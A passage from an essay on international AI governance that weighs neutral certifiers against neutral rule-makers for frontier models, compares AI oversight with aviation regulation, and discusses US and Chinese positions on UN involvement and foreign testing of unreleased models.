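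This would protect secrets well, and a government might accept an audit of its regulator more easily than a foreign verdict on its best company. But each state would still judge its own developers in every case. This matters less in aviation, because a weak regulator's failures will show up over an airline's thousands of flights, and the airline's own passengers are on board. An AI regulator might judge only two or three models a year, and one wrong decision could cause a disaster before any auditor noticed a pattern.

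### Whether the leading powers would join

None of these arrangements will control the most capable models unless the United States and China take part or other countries can put pressure on American and Chinese companies. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Earlier in the year, his government had also opposed the appointment of the UN panel's first members, although the panel can't impose rules.

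China's public position is more favourable to outside bodies. In September a foreign ministry spokesman said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, alongside the dialogue with the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). When a reporter asked in November about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries, another spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive groups (界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026)). But supporting the UN requires little of China while no UN body can inspect a Chinese laboratory. Letting foreign testers examine an unreleased model would be much better evidence that China is willing to accept outside scrutiny.

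A government that intends to obey a treaty has more to lose if outsiders set the threshold than if they only judge compliance. Outsiders who set the threshold can stop its companies from building a model that it considers safe. An accurate verdict on compliance hurts the government only if it has broken the rules, and outside judges also give it a reliable verdict on its rival, which it could not trust the rival to supply. The leading powers should therefore find neutral certifiers easier to accept than neutral rule-makers.

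Secrecy makes it harder to involve other states in testing. A government that plans to obey every limit may still refuse foreign testers because they could learn how its best models work, and a fair verdict would not make up for that. Choosing a threshold requires much less access to any one company's secrets. The two powers might therefore let other states help set the threshold but not test the models, though they might also do the reverse.

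Their willingness could change quickly after a serious accident, or if either came to fear that the other was cheating. Other countries could make neutral deciders easier to accept by setting them up now. An institute that has tested dozens of published models, passed blind trials of its skill and kept companies' secrets for several years would be much harder to reject as incompetent or unsafe than one that exists only in a draft treaty.
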